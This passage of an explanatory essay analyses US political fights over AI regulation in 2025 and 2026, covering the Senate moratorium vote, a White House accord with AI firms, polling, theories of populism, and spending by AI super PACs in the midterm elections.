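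They seemed to be doing what the public wanted. Two weeks earlier, a YouGov survey of 763 people who had voted in 2024 found 55% against the moratorium, 18% for it and 27% unsure, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). The institute had criticised the moratorium, but its question gave no reasons for or against it. An earlier poll by a children's advocacy group included the argument that the ban "could roll back protections for kids and teens", and 70% of voters opposed the ban (Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws*). A delegate should rely on the 55% figure, which was still a clear majority.

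Senators agreed less than the tally suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, acknowledging that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" (*Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*). Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans objected because their states already had AI laws they valued or could lose broadband grants. An Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado (2025) reports that a majority of Republican governors had written to Congress opposing the moratorium, and that parents whose children had died after online harms asked senators to remove it. Senators therefore had plenty of reasons to vote for removal even if they ignored all polls.

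Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had negotiated the compromise with Cruz, comes closest to meeting Pitkin's standard. She withdrew from the deal and explained why in terms Tennesseans could judge without technical knowledge. She said that its wording could let technology companies keep exploiting children and artists, and that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed its own protections (Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

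The vote also counts against the idea that the industry always wins. *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority for large companies including Microsoft and Meta. But the vote doesn't refute Gilens and Page, because the affluent and many organised groups sided with the majority, and we can't tell whether the majority would have won without them. In the YouGov survey, 67% of high-income voters opposed the moratorium, more than in any other income group, and unions, churches and state attorneys general had organised against it.

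The victory was also incomplete. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* reports that 57% of voters that November opposed putting a similar ban in a military spending bill and 19% supported it. Public opinion had helped to block the ban in Congress, but in December Trump signed an executive order, which needed no vote. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

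### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. The signatories will meet to write standards themselves, and the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains.

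Quinnipiac University published its poll the next day. Its respondents had supported "requiring" companies to meet independent standards. The accord gave them the outside evaluators, but neither the requirement nor the independent standards. It also relied on the leaders of AI companies, in whom 74% of respondents had little or no trust.

A president acting as a trustee could defend the accord. Companies could start on it at once, while senators were still negotiating their bill, and its text does not rule out turning the commitments into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who wanted slower development, signed it and called it "a start", while David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Trump's reason for haste was that "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence'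 accord*). That reason appeals to the national interest, as Pitkin would want. But Quinnipiac's respondents had accepted slower development in return for standards, so he still owed them an explanation of why that trade was a mistake.

His administration had made such an account harder to check. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the administration agreed with leading AI companies on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and kept it from the public. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Voters can't assess an official's reasons for departing from their wishes if they can't see what he agreed to instead.

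People who want officials to discount uninformed opinion usually hope that experts will decide instead. In this case the regulated companies had most of the influence. They know more about their models than anyone else, and outside evaluators may bring expertise, but an evaluator whom a company can hire and dismiss isn't neutral. Money also influences the public, through campaigns on both sides, so following polls wouldn't remove its influence. But those spending it have fewer people to persuade when a handful of executives and officials settle a policy in private. Neutral experts are likely to be in charge only if someone other than the companies appoints them, pays them and publishes their findings. Otherwise, discounting the public mostly increases the influence of better-funded opinion.

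The legislator with the safety bill may soon face this choice in practice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a House bill on frontier AI to let stricter state laws survive and to add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new models. If the legislator decides that the accord is enough and votes against binding rules, she should explain to her constituents why auditors chosen by the companies will protect them as well as independent standards would. She could also ask the companies to publish the auditors' reports so that voters can check whether she was right.

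## Judging claims to speak for the people against technology elites

If the legislator votes against binding rules, a challenger may tell her constituents that she sided with AI billionaires against the people. No poll supports a claim that broad, because the people include those who disagree with the majority. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards, so about one in seven did not. Researchers who study populism have tried to distinguish an ordinary appeal to a majority from a claim to speak for everyone who counts.

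### Two definitions of populism

*The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), by the political scientist Cas Mudde, gives a widely used definition of populism as the view that society is divided into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and that politics should express the people's general will. This view leaves most policy questions open, so politicians can combine it with socialism, nationalism or almost anything else. The division is moral. A union leader who says that AI companies want to pay lower wages is describing a conflict of interest, but her claim becomes populist if she adds that the companies' owners are corrupt and that the whole people is united against them.

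Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist at Princeton, sets a stricter standard in *What Is Populism?* (2016). He points out that almost every opposition politician criticises elites. Populists, he argues, also claim that they alone represent the people, which implies that anyone who disagrees either belongs to the elite or isn't really one of the people. Evidence can't easily disprove this claim, because a populist who loses an election can say that the real people stayed silent or that the elite rigged the vote.

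Suppose a senator tells his colleagues that most voters want safety tests for AI and that his bill would require them. He is making an ordinary appeal to majority support, which his colleagues can check against the polls. If he adds that only a corrupt elite opposes the bill, his claim becomes populist by Mudde's definition. If he also says that senators who vote against the bill don't represent real Americans, his claim meets Müller's definition too.

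### How each side invokes the people

Politicians on the left and right make similar complaints about the people who own AI companies. Senator Sanders argued in October 2025 that the multibillionaires developing AI would let corporations wipe out tens of millions of jobs. In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a conservative conference that the AI revolution was working against the working man and for a rich elite. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, has complained that a nail salon in Washington faces more restrictions than AI developers do.

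Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quotes the Democratic senator Chris Murphy as saying that "the rich and the powerful control the Trump White House". After the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, urged House Democrats to "protect Americans' jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would have to "plant new forests".

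All of these politicians describe an elite that acts against ordinary people. But in these statements, none of them claims to be the only one who represents the people, so the statements don't meet Müller's definition. Murphy also told Weigel that "people want AI, but they want to be protected from abuse", which is a fair description of most polls.

The industry's campaign groups have answered by attacking the critics' motives and methods. Leading the Future's leaders had warned lawmakers about "demagoguery" in January. Their first target was Alex Bores, the New York state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, which sets safety standards for AI developers. Josh Vlasto, the network's spokesman, told Weigel that Bores was a tool of the effective altruism movement, and warned that populist distractions could make the country lose the AI race. Calling someone a demagogue criticises how he wins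 support, but doesn't show that the rules he wants are bad or that most people don't want them.

The industry's allies also make populist appeals. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that a conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, paid for an advertisement in Kansas warning that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit". The advertisement presents politicians who want rules as the self-serving elite. Similarly, Vlasto treated Bores's bill as somebody else's scheme, and Sacks blamed donors for the public's distrust.

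### What the exit polls measured

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. In NBC News' exit poll, which included early voters, two-thirds of respondents expected AI to harm society more than it helps, according to NDTV Profit.

It is harder to tell how much this affected their votes. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes what appears to be the same result as a question about data centres alone, which 23% called crucial and 33% a major factor in their vote for Congress. The narrower wording is probably right, because CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also says that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. But CBS and NBC may have been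 reporting the same interviews, since Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* says that NBC ran its poll jointly with other news organisations.

In another poll, AI came last, at 1%, among the things that drove people's votes, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both results can be right if voters could call many issues major but choose only one main reason for their vote. In that case, of the 56% who called AI a major issue, at least 55 points were people who cared more about something else.

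NBC also asked voters to choose the country's most important problem from six options. The economy came first with 39% and the state of democracy second with 33%, but AI was not on the list, so we can't tell where it would have ranked. A January survey of 8,559 people by Blue Rose Research (2026) is a better guide. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, though it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

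When Cygnal asked which industries the winning Democrats should crack down on, respondents still put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. People can want a government to act on an issue that had little to do with why they elected it.

### What the funding networks' records measure

Two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI rules during the elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has received money from Anthropic and its chief executive, wants stricter safeguards. According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, as did 10 of Public First's 17. Two of Leading the Future's races, including one for the Senate in Mississippi, were still undecided at the time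 of that count.

In these records, 85% of Leading the Future's candidates won, compared with 59% of Public First's. This suggests that Leading the Future did better, but a network can also raise its win rate by giving money to candidates who are certain to win. A network that backed 40 such candidates and lost seven of eight close races would also win 41 of 48, or 85%.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats and did badly in the close races it entered. Darline Graham, a Republican senator, lost with 46.5% of the vote in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". Laurie Buckhout lost in North Carolina, and Aaron Flint lost in Montana, where the race was too close to call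 the next morning. One exception was the Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who kept a contested seat after Leading the Future had supported him in the primaries.

Leading the Future's best-known victory came in June, when Bores lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the network defeated a critic without gaining an ally. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then backed out of a planned $25 million donation after many of his employees objected.

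Reports of the networks' spending seem to conflict, mostly because they count different things. The table adds figures from Sledge's analysis of election filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) and from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, total by its own count | Over $63 million | NDTV Profit |
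| Leading the Future, total | At least $54 million | NDTV Profit |
| All AI super PACs, on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | Stan |
| Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| Leading the Future, primaries only | $27.4 million | UA.News |
| Leading the Future, general election only | About $10 million | Stan |

The two networks' totals come to $117 million, which is $38 million more than all AI super PACs spent on congressional seats. State elections account for a little of the gap, since Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. The rest could be staff, transfers to other groups and advertising that supported no candidate. Figures for Graham's race range from $2 million to $4.8 million, mainly because the lowest leaves out one of the two super PACs that backed her.

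White's headline total of $250 million is higher still because it includes money from the cryptocurrency industry. She found that crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning and had spent $74.7 million on that side. But more than $64 million of crypto money went into one Senate race in Ohio, so the total is a poor measure of how voters treated candidates backed by AI money.

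### Whether voters gave Congress a mandate

Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Miller and colleagues report that some members of Congress see a mandate to act against large technology companies. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the vote was a referendum on Trump and the economy, and called describing it as an AI election "wish-casting".

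Much of the evidence supports Kovacevich. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* reports that roughly four in ten people in the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 said they had voted to express opposition to Trump. CBS News reports that economic issues also hurt his party. Democratic candidates who attacked data centres won in a year when Democrats were winning almost everywhere.

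The Republicans whom Public First supported provide a rough test of whether voters chose candidates by their position on AI. If voters did, these Republicans should have done better than the ones Leading the Future supported. But in the closest races, most Republicans funded by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Party seems to have mattered much more than which side of the AI industry funded a candidate.

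Candidates' positions were also too unclear for the results to show much about what voters wanted on AI. Governor Greg Abbott promoted Texas as the "epicenter of AI development", then announced a halt to new data-centre permits, and still lost. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, was among Leading the Future's main beneficiaries but called for "federal guardrails", so a vote for him was hardly a vote for light regulation.

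Votes on data centres are much clearer. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Mills reports that voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals supporting construction. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. These places don't represent the country, since 21 of the measures were in Ohio and people seldom hold such a vote unless there is already a dispute. Still, 76% of voters in NBC's exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community. In the places that voted, the results come close to an instruction to officials, because people voted on a specific measure.

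That command does not extend to frontier AI. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed having a data centre built in their community. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that when people explained their opposition in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. A law requiring companies to test their models for dangerous abilities would not address worries about the local water supply.

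The same researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. They suggest the issue helped Democrats win. It may have, but some voters could instead have adopted the position of a candidate they already preferred, as Achen and Bartels would expect. A stronger test would compare Democrats who campaigned against data centres with similar Democrats who did not.

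The political theorist Ernesto Laclau described in *On Populist Reason* (2005) how separate complaints can turn into a movement. People with different unmet demands come to see themselves as one people because they face the same opponent, and a symbol stands for all their demands. Data centres fit the description of such a symbol well. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent fears about lost jobs and rising energy prices, as well as corruption by "Big Tech oligarchs".

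A coalition like this can agree on its opponent without agreeing on a remedy. The Democrats' wider coalition had the same weakness. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) reports that its members were united against Trump but split over the issues that matter most. New committee chairs have good grounds to hold hearings on AI, but they can't claim that voters chose a particular bill on frontier models.

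### What populist appeals can achieve and damage

In a 2012 book they edited, Mudde and Cristóbal Rovira Kaltwasser treat populism as a possible threat to democracy that can also act as a corrective by raising issues the main parties neglect. AI policy offers some evidence of this corrective effect. Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's race for governor, publicly backed state AI rules opposed by the donors to Leading the Future, even though that network had spent over $2 million on him. In 2025, the network's non-profit arm began running advertisements that called for some AI standards. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending, according to NDTV Profit.

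But frightened politicians may only appear to act. Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some data-centre permits after Abbott's announcement, and the state then shut down its automatic system. A public that watches closely enough to notice such gaps can get politicians to do more of what they promised.

Populist appeals do the most damage when they treat disagreement as proof of corruption. A resident may want a data centre for the tax revenue, and earlier in the year more people told CBS News that data centres helped local tax revenue than said they hurt it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's panel that some parts of the country want the economic development. Politicians can also take a network's money and still reject its policy, as Donalds did.

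Some accusations about money are true and important, but they need to be specific. Bot Mutiny reports that an analysis found Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this breaks disclosure rules. Regulators can investigate that allegation, but the charge that everyone who opposes a moratorium has sold out is too broad for anyone to investigate.

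Some technology money supports AI rules, so it is also wrong to picture the people on one side and technology money on the other. Public First drew on Anthropic's wealth, although Anthropic stipulated that its own donations to an associated non-profit could not go towards elections. A group funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen supported Manny Rutinel, who helped to write Colorado's AI law and then won a seat in Congress, with $977,000. Voters who rejected every candidate backed by technology money would reject some of the strongest supporters of AI rules.

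Anger at an elite can also lead to blunt measures. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott, has promised a moratorium on building data centres in Texas. The moratorium would protect residents from noise, but it would not stop companies from building elsewhere or control what their models do. But if nobody can measure how dangerous a new system is, a temporary halt may be easier to enforce than a detailed safety standard. Supporters of a halt still need to show that it would reduce the danger, and the unpopularity of the people it would hurt does not show that.

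### Questions for anyone who claims to speak for the people

Müller's and Mudde's definitions suggest questions that an official can put to either side.

| Question | Answer from someone appealing to a majority | Answer from a populist |
|---|---|---|
| What would show that you are wrong about the public? | A fair poll or vote that goes the other way | Nothing, because the elite must have rigged any such result |
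| Why do your opponents disagree with you? | They expect different effects or have other priorities | They are corrupt, or not part of the real people |
| How do you judge political money? | By the same standard for both sides | Only the other side's money corrupts |
| What would you accept instead of your policy? | Another measure that solves the problem | Nothing, because compromise betrays the people |

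Real politicians rarely give such clear answers, so an official may have to infer them from how people explain their wins and losses. Public First spent about $15 million to help Bores, nearly twice the roughly $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. Supporters of AI rules who say that industry money defeated him in June and that the people spoke in November therefore have to explain why the larger sum failed. Leading the Future has a similar problem if it cites its 41 winners as evidence of public support, since most of them would have won without it.

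An industry argument can also pass these tests. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt said that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so its supporters should build a broad coalition. He may have hoped that seeking 60 votes would weaken the rules, but he was right about the votes and accused nobody of betraying the people.

The last question in the table would help the legislator most with the challenger who accuses her of siding with billionaires. She could ask whether he would support the White House accord if a public agency, instead of the companies, chose the auditors and published their findings. If he says yes, they disagree about how to supervise AI companies, and voters can compare their plans. If he says no agreement with billionaires could be acceptable, she can ask what he would do about the danger instead.
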